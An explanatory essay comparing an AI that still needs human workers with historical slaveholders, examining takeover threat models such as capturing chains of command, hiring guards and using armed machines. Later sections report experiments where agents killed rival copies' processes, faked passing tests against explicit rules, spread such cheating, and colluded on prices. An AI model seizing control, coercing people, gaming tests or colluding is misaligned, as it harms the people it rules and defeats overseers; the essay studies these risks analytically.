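# How an AI that depends on human workers would differ from historical masters of coerced labor

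## Why slavery enters the debate about AI takeover

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control, against human wishes, over decisions that humans now make. People who study this risk disagree about how it could happen, partly because AI systems run on hardware that people build, power and repair. Some writers conclude that seizing control would be self-defeating for an AI until machines can do that work. Others respond that under slavery and serfdom, ruling groups lived for generations on the work of people they held by force.

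Coerced labor is work obtained by force or threat from people who are not free to leave. A master is a person or group that lives off this work, such as a Spartan citizen whose grain came from helots, a Caribbean sugar planter, or a Russian landlord before 1861. Masters needed their workers, and the dispute is about how much an AI that still needs human workers would resemble those masters.

### What AI systems need people for

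The most immediate need is electricity. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, points out in a blog post that data centers draw power from a grid that people operate, and that countless parts of the grid can break and need replacing. Cooling equipment needs the same upkeep. Graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, last about five to seven years, according to the post. Replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with only a few key companies at each step. Engineers carry much of the knowledge in their heads, having learned it by apprenticeship, and other organizations have found it hard to copy. Such a supply chain has chokepoints where a few workers can stop everything downstream.

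Other necessary work is more ordinary. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a published conversation with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR, the journalist Timothy B. Lee mentions miners, loggers, and the people who climb telephone poles or move through crawl spaces to connect fiber-optic cable. These jobs are scattered, and if a mine in Chile supplies something essential, somebody has to be at that mine. Humanoid robots could in principle take over such work, but there are few of them and they are not yet very useful. Epoch AI, in *How fast could robot production scale up*, estimates that the supply of one component, the high-precision gears called reducers, limits humanoid output to roughly 500,000 a year, about thirty times current production.

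AIs would no longer need all this human work if they became what Cotra calls self-sufficient. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she defined self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that sustain them, that would survive the loss of humanity. If every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely." Robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings. Growth would also require mining high-purity quartz, turning it into wafers, etching the wafers into chips, and building new data centers and power stations.

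The definition of self-sufficiency covers what people have deployed as well as what AI can do. An AI that could run every power plant with robots would not be self-sufficient if nobody had built the robots and people still ran the plants. Cotra expects the gap between capability and deployment to be short, because AI companies and chipmakers will race to automate their own operations.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. For now, AI depends on people almost completely. In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output to zero. Even on her faster forecast, there may be years when AI systems are very capable but still need human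 labor, and the comparison with masters is about those years.

### The argument from dependence

The idea that machines will spare us because they need us dates back to at least 1863, when the English novelist Samuel Butler published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in a New Zealand newspaper. He predicted that machines would become the superior race but would still treat people kindly, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones.

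Laid out in steps, the modern argument from dependence goes like this:

1. AI systems cannot keep running for long without human labor.
2. An AI cannot be confident that machines would do this labor well enough until it has tried them, and people would probably notice the trial.
3. A takeover would cost the AI the labor it needs, because the workers would die, flee, refuse or fight.
4. An AI with long-term goals will not do something that is likely to end its own operation.
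5. So an AI with long-term goals will not take over while it needs human labor.

An AI Impacts post defends the argument in the extreme case where an AI kills everybody. It responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who suggested in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. The post argues that the AI would then have destroyed the system that sustains it. An AI could practice the necessary skills beforehand, but running a chip factory is much harder to hide than a deceptive intention. The post concedes that an AI without long-term goals might not care whether it survives, but adds that such an AI would have less reason to seek power. One commenter objected that the post doesn't try to think from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial solutions to the problems it lists.

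In a 2026 research note on robotics, cross-posted to the forum LessWrong, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving extends the argument from extinction to takeover. It argues that an AI undermines its own survival if it compromises the people who maintain it. It calls self-sufficiency "a prerequisite for any durable AI takeover" and credits the point to Cotra.

Cotra herself makes the narrower claim that AI systems would need to be self-sufficient before they killed every last person. In the same Planned Obsolescence post, she finds it plausible that AI systems could seize power and keep "robust control" of the world while still needing people for essential physical work. She adds that they might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lack. Step 3 is therefore much easier to defend as a claim about extinction than as a claim about takeover, because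 killing the workers would certainly end their work, but ruling them might not.

Some milder, related arguments are about the terms on which people and AI would live together. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who wrote in 2022 that people who remain indispensable "retain bargaining power in labor markets and in political decision-making." From a labor perspective, Jacobin's *The Sorcerer’s Apprentice Problem in the Age of AI* (2026) describes AI as wholly dependent on human labor, but it focuses on who controls the technology and does not present this dependence as protection against a takeover.

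### The reply from history

Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything humans do, if the people were willing. He doubts they would put up with it.

Masters depended on their workers for food, income and often daily care, yet ruled them for generations because refusing was worse for the workers than obeying. An AI might similarly enslave or persuade the people with the relevant skills until it had learned those skills itself, which AI Impacts considers as an objection to its own argument. It accepts that this could work if the AI got all of the relevant people to cooperate, but thinks that would be hard because there are so many of them and they live so far apart.

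Butler predicted that machines would treat people kindly, but a page later he wrote that "more men are daily bound down as slaves to tend them," and he ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. He evidently saw no contradiction in machines ruling the people they depended on.

The strength of the reply depends on what it is used to show. If the argument from dependence rests on a general rule that nobody can dominate the people whose work keeps them alive, a single slave society refutes the rule. Showing that an AI could do what masters did is much harder, because the AI would need whatever made it possible for masters. The reply can also support three different claims, and the historical evidence is stronger for some than for others.

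A master can depend on workers and still dominate them. Slavery and serfdom lasted for centuries in many parts of the world, and masters held people in bondage because they needed the labor.

Dependence does not ensure decent treatment. A master had reason to keep workers alive and able to work, but that is a low standard. In the LessWrong post *Wanted the AIs will need humans arguments*, Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, asked readers for examples of the view that AI will need people. One commenter replied that needing humans "is not equivalent to a good outcome."

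Mohseni explains why with bargaining theory. A bargain guarantees each side only its disagreement point, meaning what it would have if the two sides failed to agree. The equivalent for an individual worker is her outside option, the best she could get by refusing or leaving. Let *b* stand for how well off humans were before AI, and let δ be the fraction of this that they would lose if bargaining broke down. Their disagreement point is then (1 − δ)*b*. If people would lose 40 percent in a breakdown, they would do better to accept any deal that left them with more than 60 percent, even one that left them far worse off than if the AI had never existed. Whips and slave patrols worked the same way, by making refusal worse than work.

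In Mohseni's worked example, an AI that cares nothing for people keeps providing the share of resources that sustains human labor and institutions for as long as it needs them. Yet people fall below their pre-AI standard while the AI still depends on them, because its bargaining power has grown. Mohseni chose the numbers for illustration, so the example shows only that this can happen, not when or how likely it is.

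Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, reach a compatible result using a different approach. They model populations of AI systems that compete to multiply, suffer failures that hit many copies at once, and rely on people to restore them. When the systems cannot restore themselves, the AI population shrinks as the human population does, and under the model's assumptions AI never drives humans to extinction. Competition favors AI behavior that benefits people only if people direct their help toward the systems that have benefited them. In this model, AI's dependence on people is enough to protect human survival but does not guarantee human welfare.

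**Dependence does not give workers usable power.** The evidence for this claim is mixed. Enslaved people slowed their work, broke tools and ran away, and in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, they overthrew their masters in a revolution that began in 1791. Workers also have some leverage in theory. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a hostile AI, stronger than humans, that chooses between trading with them and stealing from them. In the model, the AI takes only part of what people make even when they have nowhere to flee, and they can make theft unprofitable by threatening to produce no more than they need to live on. But that threat requires many people to hold back together, and much of an overseer's job was to prevent this. Whether workers can use their importance depends on what they know, whether they can coordinate and what happens to the first ones who stop working.

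### How to test the comparison

The argument by analogy is that masters depended on the workers they enslaved and still ruled them, so an AI that depended on human workers could rule them too. But masters could rule despite this dependence because they had weapons, allies, laws and patrols, and because the workers had nowhere to run. The analogy therefore applies to AI only to the extent that an AI would have these advantages or substitutes for them.

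A difference between the two cases is therefore relevant if it bears on something that kept masters in control. One can check this by imagining the historical case with that feature changed and asking whether the masters would still have kept control. For example, planters dealt in cotton and an AI would want chips. That difference is irrelevant by itself, but it matters if force works better for some kinds of work than for others, which may be true. An overseer could weigh the cotton a person had picked, but it is harder to measure how carefully a technician adjusted a machine. A relevant difference can favor either side, and the side it favors can change over time.

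Butler's letter contains a small example of the method. He compared people under machine rule to livestock, but noticed that machines, unlike farmers, cannot eat us. This difference supports his prediction of kind treatment, since farmers kill many of the animals they depend on for meat. He also noticed that machines might one day reproduce without human help, which weakens his prediction because it would end the dependence that was supposed to protect us.

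A more recent case comes from a 2023 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested to the AI researcher Carl Shulman that colonizers spared conquered populations because the people were a large part of what made a territory valuable, and that an AI might have no such reason to spare humans. But an AI would have that reason as long as it needed human labor, so the difference Patel describes would begin only when that need ended.

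Seven differences pass this test, and each needs its own examination. Their number matters little, because one of them, such as the workers' ability to cut the power, could outweigh the others.

| Part of the comparison | Human masters | An AI that needs human workers |
|---|---|---|
| Force and numbers | Could carry weapons and recruit armed allies | Has to act through people, or through machines that people maintain |
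| Copying | Each had one body, which a rebel could kill | Could run as many copies, on hardware that workers can switch off |
| Workers' knowledge | Workers generally knew who ruled them | Could use unwitting workers, who do a task without knowing who it is for or what it serves |
| Persuasion | Added religion, law and custom to force | Might try to replace force with arguments fitted to each person |
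| Surveillance | Relied on overseers, who could watch only so many people | Could use cameras, phones and software to watch far more |
| Pay | Held workers by force, though some also offered rewards | Might simply hire people, above all for care-intensive work, whose value depends on attention and goodwill more than on visible effort |
| Duration | Expected their heirs to need workers too | Might expect to replace its workers within years |

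## The numbers, weapons and allies that masters needed

Slave owners lived among people who had good reason to want them gone. In the *Republic*, Plato uses a thought experiment to explain why these owners felt safe. A rich man with fifty slaves does not fear them at home, because other free people would come to his rescue. If a god moved him, his family, his property and his slaves to a wilderness where no free person could help, he would be terrified that the slaves would kill his family. To survive, he would have to flatter some of the slaves, make them promises, and free them against his will.

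The man still has the same slaves and property. He has lost only the fellow citizens who protected him. Owners were safe at home because they protected one another. There, "the entire state is ready to defend each citizen," so a slave who killed his owner would have had to face the whole city.

Plato then has the god surround the man with neighbors who believe that nobody may be another person's master, and who would severely punish any master they caught. An AI that seized one country while people still governed the others would be in much the same position.

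### Why rulers cannot rely on fear alone

In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume applied similar reasoning to governments in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He argued that the governed always have force on their side because they outnumber their rulers, so the rulers have only "opinion" to support them. By this he meant people's beliefs that the government benefits them, that the rulers have a right to power, and that property rightly belongs to its owners. He thought this held even for despots. A sultan of Egypt might drive his ordinary subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamluks, the soldiers he relied on to do this, "like men, by their opinion."

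Hume argued that fear alone can't explain why soldiers obey a tyrant, because one man can overpower only a few people by his own strength. People fear him because they believe others will carry out his orders. Fear can therefore strengthen a government that already has some support, but it can't create one. An AI has no bodily strength, so Hume's argument applies fully to it until it controls machines that can fight.

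In *Reflections on Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) distinguished power from violence, both of which Hume's word "force" covers. Power, in her sense, is what people have when they act together, and it requires numbers, whereas a few people with good enough implements can do a great deal of violence. But somebody has to use the weapons. She wrote that governments have always been far stronger than rebels in a contest of violence, but that this superiority lasts only as long as soldiers and police obey. In the Hungarian Revolution of 1956, weapons changed hands within a few hours.

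Hannah Arendt considered slavery the most despotic form of rule known, and held that even there the masters' control rested more on their "organized solidarity" than on superior weapons. She allowed that robot soldiers might be the one exception to the rule that violence depends on power, since they could remove the human element and let one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased.

If Plato and Arendt are right, masters' safety should have depended on whether they stood together, even when the people they enslaved greatly outnumbered them. Slave societies in the Americas varied enough in the masters' unity and in the ratio of enslaved people to masters to test this.

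### Masters and enslaved people in the Americas

The population figures for Jamaica, then a British sugar colony, come from *Security, Taxation and the Imperial System in Jamaica, 1721–1782*, by the historians Burnard and Graham. Those for Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, come from a Macmillan history textbook. The figures for the United States come from the 1860 census and cover all the states where slavery was legal.

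| Place and date | Enslaved people | White people | Enslaved people per white person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica, 1673 | 7,768 | about 8,000 | 1 |
| Jamaica, 1750 | 150,000 | about 10,000 | 15 |
| Jamaica, 1782 | 240,000 | at most 15,000 | at least 16 |
| Saint-Domingue, late 1700s | about 500,000 | about 40,000 | 12 to 13 |
| US slave states, 1860 | about 4 million | about 8 million | 0.5 |

Enslaved people outnumbered a planter on his own land, which fits Arendt's claim that slaves always outnumbered their master. But across the US South there were about two white people for every enslaved person, and in 1860 enslaved people were a majority only in South Carolina and Mississippi.

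The ratio did affect the scale of resistance. Historians have identified more than a hundred armed rebellions by enslaved people in the Americas, according to *Slave uprisings in french colonies*, an article from the French national library (BnF). About fifteen of them, all in the Caribbean, had at least 1,000 enslaved participants. In North America, only one revolt between the American Revolution and 1848 seems to have drawn more than a hundred, in Louisiana in 1811.

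But the ratio does not explain who won. White people were a smaller share of the population in Jamaica than in Saint-Domingue, yet they stayed in control until the British Parliament abolished slavery in the 1830s.

### How Jamaica's masters learned to cooperate

Jamaica's lawmakers worried about the ratio of white people to slaves and tried to change it. A law that UNB Libraries has put online dates the island's "act for regulating servants" to 1681. It required owners to keep white servants in proportion to the number of their slaves, to strengthen the island's defenses. Another Jamaican act in the UNB Libraries collection excused ships' captains from port charges if they brought in fifty white male servants on one voyage.

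The colony's Deficiency Acts fined estate owners who had too few white people for the number of Black people on their land. The laws rarely achieved their purpose. Burnard and Graham explain that a white overseer often cost more than the fine, so planters treated the fine as a business expense. They chose enslaved men as drivers to supervise the field workers. The colony often spent the fines on its military. Attempts to attract settlers also failed, partly because yellow fever and malaria killed so many of them.

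These laws failed because each planter's interests differed from those of planters as a group. A planter who hired fewer white men kept all the savings, while the added risk of a revolt fell on every white person on the island. In Jamaica, somebody had to organize and pay for the help that Plato, in his story, assumes the city is ready to give.

Burnard's *Violence in Jamaica* uses the diaries of Thomas Thistlewood, an overseer who arrived in Jamaica in 1750, to compare the years before and after the island's great rebellion of 1760. In the 1750s, the law gave white people almost unlimited authority over enslaved people but expected them to do their own policing. In 1752, a runaway named Congo Sam attacked Thistlewood while enslaved men from his estate stood by and watched. The magistrates did not punish Sam, because Sam's wealthy owner did not want his property disfigured. Other rich planters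 threatened to prosecute or whip Thistlewood for whipping their slaves.

In 1756, twenty-eight people ran away from the estate, which lost 665 days of work as a result. Thistlewood sent trusted enslaved men to look for them, which took another 95 days of work. His diary for that year mentions only one case of a fellow overseer sending a runaway back.

Thistlewood was less isolated than the man in Plato's wilderness, since Jamaica had courts, a militia and some British troops. Still, he relied on some of the men he held, and once had to send one of them to fetch his gun when a man came at him with a knife. Plato would have predicted that he'd treat them generously, but he mostly tried to control people through terror, using floggings, chains, rape and tortures of his own invention. An isolated master might therefore become more brutal instead of more generous, and so might an AI with few allies.

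Tacky's Revolt in 1760 changed how the island's white population behaved. Teams of white people began to help Thistlewood look for runaways, and patrols rode between plantations at Christmas, when masters most feared a rising. The authorities took over some of the punishments, and Thistlewood gave up his most sadistic tortures. In 1771, only three people ran away from him, although by then he had moved from a sugar estate to a livestock farm, where conditions were less harsh. When enslaved people in St. Mary's Parish rebelled in 1765, informers and a better-led militia kept the revolt small.

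At least 18,000 enslaved Jamaicans took part in a rising at Christmas 1831, so Burnard goes too far in concluding that better preparation ended the possibility of a major rebellion. But the colony's forces defeated that rising too. Burnard and Graham describe a 1776 plot that took shape after a British regiment left for North America and could have become as large as Tacky's Revolt. The plotters evidently paid attention to how much help their masters could call on.

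The American South had patrols much earlier. South Carolina set them up by law in 1704, and other colonies followed. Patrollers stopped enslaved people on the roads, checked their passes, searched their cabins and whipped those out without permission. Many of the patrollers owned no slaves. Their service cost planters little, and slavery gave even poor white men a rank above every enslaved person. Burnard quotes a planter who noticed the same thing in the West Indies in the 1790s, where white people of every class displayed a "conscious equality" with one another.

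Masters also made deals for help from people outside their own group. Jamaica's Maroons, many of whom had escaped slavery or descended from people who had, fought the colony for years from the mountains. In 1739 they signed treaties under which they kept their freedom and returned runaways. Censuses after the treaties counted only 664 Maroons, including 273 men, but they played a large part in suppressing the slave revolt of 1760. Burnard and Graham report that the Maroons wavered at first, possibly to see who would win. On May 29, the rebels routed a party of militia. Four days later, two detachments of Maroons joined soldiers and militia in an attack that killed many rebels and ended the crisis.

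Over the century, the colony's taxes rose from 1–3 percent of national income to 6–8 percent, and 60–70 percent of the revenue went toward defense against slave revolts and foreign invasion. Planters accepted these taxes because they controlled the spending.

### Why the Haitian Revolution succeeded

Most slave revolts in the Americas lasted only days, weeks or months. BnF says they were hard to organize because enslaved people from different parts of Africa were divided, repression was brutal, and informers were rewarded with freedom. Running away, usually alone and for a short time, was much more common.

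In Saint-Domingue, the masters were already fighting one another when the revolt began. The French Revolution had split the white colonists into hostile factions. The white colonists were also fighting the colony's roughly 30,000 free people of color, many of mixed ancestry, who wanted equality with white people. Free men of color had usually opposed slave revolts, because many of them owned slaves. The colony had also recently deported half its garrison.

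In August 1791, enslaved people on the northern plain rose up and burned the plantations. Tens of thousands eventually joined them. They were poorly armed, and colonial forces soon drove them off the plain but could not defeat them in the mountains. In 1792, France sent 12,000 soldiers, and tropical fevers quickly killed or disabled most of them.

The events of 1793 in Saint-Domingue are the best evidence for Plato and Arendt. White colonists and free people of color finally joined forces, and for the first time the insurgents looked likely to lose. Then France went to war with Spain and Britain, and French reinforcements could no longer cross the Atlantic safely. Spain invaded the colony and recruited the insurgents as soldiers. The French officials who governed the colony declared slavery abolished, partly in a desperate attempt to keep it French.

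Napoleon tried to reverse this. According to Macmillan's *The War of Haitian Independence*, he sent an expedition that landed in 1802 and arrested Toussaint Louverture, the former slave who by then controlled the colony. But WorldAtlas' *What Happened in the Haitian Revolution?* recounts that in 1803 yellow fever and rebel attacks weakened the French army, and a new war with Britain cut it off by sea. Haiti declared independence on January 1, 1804.

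The insurgents in Saint-Domingue could not have won without numbers and courage, but enslaved people in Jamaica had both and lost. In Saint-Domingue, the masters were also divided, disease destroyed the troops sent to help them, and a foreign power armed the rebels. People resisting an AI might also get help from a government that it did not control.

### British India and the problem of loyal guards

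British rule in India seems to show that rulers need very few of their own people. In the 1850s, the East India Company, a British trading company that had become a government, ruled or dominated more than 200 million people. Its senior civil service had about a thousand British officials. Most people in India were not slaves, so this is only partly a case of coerced labor. But it is a closer match for an AI than Jamaica in one respect, because the rulers had few of their own kind there and hired almost everyone else who worked for them.

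The Company's armies had more than 200,000 Indian soldiers, known as sepoys, and only about 40,000 European ones. Sepoys served for regular pay and a pension. They held what Hume called an opinion of interest, in that they thought serving the Company was better than the alternatives and expected the Company to last and keep its promises. Arendt similarly thought foreign occupation was so difficult that an invader would immediately look for local people to support his rule.

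In 1857, that opinion changed. Many soldiers in the Bengal army already resented the Company's annexation of Awadh, the kingdom many of them came from. Then a rumor spread that the cartridges for a new rifle, which soldiers had to bite open, were greased with cow and pig fat, an offense to both Hindus and Muslims. In May, sepoys at Meerut killed their officers, marched to Delhi and proclaimed the Mughal emperor their ruler. Most of the Bengal army mutinied or broke up, and the rebels fought with weapons and training the Company had given them.

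The British won, but only after more than a year of fighting and with the help of other Indian troops. The Company's armies in Madras and Bombay mostly stayed loyal, and soldiers from Punjab fought on the British side. Afterwards, the British government took over from the Company. It raised the proportion of British soldiers in the army from about one for every five Indians to about one for every two, and kept most of the artillery in British hands.

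Other rulers tried to choose guards with no reason to side with the population. Plato says a tyrant will use foreigners and other people's freed slaves as bodyguards, because the better citizens hate him. Egypt's sultans did this on a larger scale, buying boys from distant peoples, many of them Turkic, and training them as soldiers who had no family in Egypt and owed their position to the ruler. These soldiers were the mamluks in Hume's example.

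The method kept the mamluks apart from ordinary Egyptians, but it did not keep them loyal to the dynasty. Guards who can protect a ruler from everyone else can usually also replace him. When Sultan al-Salih Ayyub died in 1249, his son Turanshah began to favor his own followers over his father's mamluks. The mamluks killed Turanshah in 1250 and took the throne, and mamluk sultans ruled Egypt until 1517.

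### Who would enforce an AI's orders?

In the society of earpiece-wearing workers that Cotra and Lee discuss, someone would have to deal with workers who take their earpieces out. The AI could hire people to do this, use police and soldiers who already obey a government, or build machines. It might also count copies of itself as fellow masters, but the copies could not arrest anyone without people or machines to act for them.

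**Hired guards** would need to be paid in money they could spend, so banks and shops would have to keep honoring the AI's payments. The guards would also have to expect the AI to last, since they would have little reason to risk prison for an employer they thought would be gone in a month. Governments could offer them an amnesty and a larger reward for changing sides, as Jamaica offered the Maroons a treaty.

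An AI might follow Plato's tyrant and choose people with nowhere else to go, such as those who had already committed crimes on its behalf. But Plato adds that the tyrant has to get rid of everyone who is brave, wise or rich, because they are the most able to overthrow him. An AI that did the same might lose engineers it needs, since they could be among the people most able to organize resistance.

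Planters could also offer their helpers a place in the ruling group, which an AI would find harder to provide. A white patroller without slaves still belonged to that group, and hoped that his children would too. An AI could promise its guards wealth and a rank above other people, as human rulers have often done to recruit supporters, but the guards would know that they did not belong to the group in charge. If they also expected machines to replace them, they would have a strong reason to act against the AI while it still needed them.

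**Captured institutions** would save the AI from having to recruit anyone. Police officers and soldiers obey orders mainly because the orders come through a chain of command they already accept, and Hume observed that people become deeply attached to the governments they are used to. An AI that controlled a few senior officials, or the systems that pass on their orders, might benefit from that attachment. It would also inherit a tax system, as Jamaica's planters had.

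This would probably be the AI's best route while it lacks machines, because it would start with hundreds of thousands of armed people who already cooperate. The AI might not need much real support. Arendt notes that governments with almost no power have survived for long periods because nobody tested them.

Obedience can disappear quickly once somebody disobeys. Arendt describes how President Charles de Gaulle went to see his generals in 1968, when student protests had shaken the French state. He had the legal right to command them, but he needed their support, and he got it by making concessions. An AI in the same position would have to bargain with its officers, who would then learn how much it needed them. Orders to shoot striking power workers would test soldiers' obedience especially severely, since many soldiers would know people like the strikers.

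**Armed machines** would avoid this problem, because they don't need to believe that their ruler is legitimate. In the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), Roger Berkowitz argues that drones are early versions of Arendt's robot soldiers. He grants that people must still build, program and maintain them, so no tyrant would be completely independent of other people. But he thinks programmers and electricians can justify their jobs to themselves much more easily than soldiers who arrest and kill dissenters.

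An AI's dependence on human helpers might not restrain it much, because their refusal to work could take a long time to weaken it. A soldier who refuses to fire prevents the shot immediately, but if a mechanic refuses to repair a drone, the drones that already work can still threaten the mechanic. The refusal weakens the AI only as its machines break down or run out of ammunition and fuel, which takes longer if it has large stocks. With enough in reserve, an AI might be able to force people to maintain the machines that guard them.

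However, such machines would have to work without human crews. The drones now fighting in Ukraine depend on people near the front who change their batteries, attach their explosives and repair them. As long as that is so, a drone force still has soldiers who can refuse. For now, an AI would be in a weaker position than most masters were, with no armed people of its own kind and no long-established allies who gain from its rule. Reliable armed machines would remove much of that disadvantage. If machines could also repair and supply them, the AI would no longer depend on human guards, whom every earlier ruler had to keep loyal.

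An AI would lose more by killing workers than a planter did. Jamaica's planters could work and punish people to death partly because slave ships brought in roughly 15,000 new captives a year in the early 1770s, by Burnard and Graham's figures. There is no such supply of people who can run a chip factory, so an AI could carry out few death threats against them, though it could still imprison them or harm their families.

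## Copies, machines and the workers who could switch them off

An AI could add managers much faster than Jamaica's planters could add overseers, who had to grow up, learn the work and stay alive. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run many copies of it at once, each doing a different job.

An AI's copies run on hardware that people supply with electricity and cooling. Copying would give the AI more supervisors, but it would also require more machines, which workers would maintain and could switch off.

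### The argument from numbers

The best-known argument about copying comes from *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post by Holden Karnofsky on the blog Cold Takes. It argues that AI could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from an earlier report by Cotra, Karnofsky calculated that a company that had just trained the first human-level AI, perhaps around 2036, could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware.

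Epoch AI later made a similar estimate for hardware that OpenAI already had in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 model was producing roughly 19 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) a day. If a person thinks through about 240,000 tokens in a working day, that equals the output of 80 million people. But GPT-5 used many more tokens than that on software tasks that would take a person a day, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated 7 million "digital workers," with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million. These workers could replace people only on tasks that AI could already do.

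Karnofsky argues that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. The slave revolts in the Americas suggest that numbers matter less than he thinks, since Jamaica's rebels had the advantage in numbers and still lost. He also compares the AIs to rebels who avoid isolated, doomed attacks and wait for a chance to act together. In that comparison, the AIs start in the position of the enslaved, and people are the masters who own the property and can call for help. An AI would therefore have to win the kind of uprising that planters usually defeated before it could rule like a planter.

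He considers the objection that people could unplug the servers. He answers that AIs could recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or secretly use a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work. This might hide the AIs from the authorities, but the servers would still need power and repairs.

Many copies are useful only if they can work together, and they have recently become much better at this. In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a researcher and dozens of AI agents had written in 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents then repeated the task in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. Anthropic made one agent the lead and told the other 999 to expect work from it. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes.

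The second team had a head start because Anthropic gave it 47 results from the first project. Proofs are also unusually easy to divide up, since a program can check each piece. An AI directing repairs at power plants would often have no such check. Still, no planter could have found 999 competent subordinates and organized them in a day.

Hardware limited the size of these teams. When Anthropic tried to run about 100 agents on one machine, more than half of the runs failed or had to restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. An AI could add managers only as fast as it could get computing hardware, and for now people build and install nearly all of that hardware.

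### Why an AI would not need an heir

When George Washington died in 1799, his will freed the 123 people he owned, but only after his wife Martha died. Martha freed them early, at the start of 1801. Abigail Adams, who had visited her, wrote that Martha did not feel safe among people who would gain their freedom by her death.

Shutting down one copy of an AI would achieve much less than killing a human master, because another copy could start from the same file. An AI could also avoid the disorder that often followed a master's death. Heirs divided estates and sold enslaved people to pay debts, and a sultan's death gave Egypt's mamluks their chance to take the throne.

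An AI would face a succession problem of its own if it wanted to improve. AI companies now replace their leading models every few months, and a newly trained model might not share the goals of the old one. The AI could fall behind its rivals if it refused to train a successor, but if it trained one, it would have to trust the new model with its power.

A power cut would be less final for an AI than death is for a person, because the AI's file survives on a disk without electricity and its copies could run again once the power was restored. But the person needed to restore it might be a worker who had just gone on strike, so the AI would still have reason to fear a stoppage.

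### Would the copies stand together?

Human masters were safe largely because they protected one another. Identical copies of an AI would not necessarily do the same, because copies with the same training can have different tasks. If each copy cares mainly about finishing its own task, two copies with incompatible tasks would work against each other.

In August 2026, Anthropic's researchers published an experiment in which they gave three identical copies of Claude access to the same server, according to *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026). They asked each copy to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without telling it about the others. According to Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026), the agents began fighting within four hours of noticing one another. They had concluded that their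 rivals were interfering on purpose, and they killed each other's processes.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) helps to explain why the Fermat team did so much better. Agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with clear requests and answers, but do worse with long-lived peers who have their own goals and no clear rank. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) similarly found that, in four simulated settings such as a shared budget, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Appointing a leader helped the agents that shared a budget.

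Planters were peers, and those in Jamaica took decades to learn to cooperate. AI copies working for rival companies and governments would also be peers, at least at first. Copies that already answered to a single leader would have an advantage that planters lacked.

Copies also influence one another's behavior. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, with 20,111 AI agents, on how cheating spreads among them. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The rules forbade agents to get around the test and required them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents cheated by making the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that just returned the expected answer.

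Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the agents were copies of one another. When working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Cheating spread among AI agents even when it was caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated as well. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheater and let each agent see the work of six neighbors. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share who cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent in three rounds. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident in which exploits also seem to have spread among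 agents, with no evidence that any agent tried to report it.

Honest agents had some influence too. A warning in the team chat cut the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82 percent cheated despite a warning.

If these results carry over to more serious misconduct, the loyalty of copies would depend partly on what they had just read. A copy that broke human rules and seemed to get away with it could draw others in, so an AI conspiracy might grow without anyone planning it. The same process could break up a conspiracy if copies saw people reward one of them for reporting the others. However, Vaid's agents had an easy reason to imitate the cheating, since it got them a passing result, and copying a shortcut is very different from joining or betraying a takeover. One of the six models, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated.

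An AI that doubted its copies' loyalty could also stop them and start new ones from the original file, whereas a planter could not return an overseer to the state of mind he was in when hired. The agents cheated less after a similar fresh start. Of those that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent, not much above the 32 percent for agents with no such history.

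### The same fault in every copy

Copies that think alike can cooperate without talking. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese summary of Anthropic's experiments, reports that agents built on the same model varied little and often made the same important decisions. Some jointly kept prices high by reading public signals, without communicating directly. Jamaica's planters needed an assembly, taxes and a militia to act together, but copies might achieve some of that coordination by each working out what the others would do.

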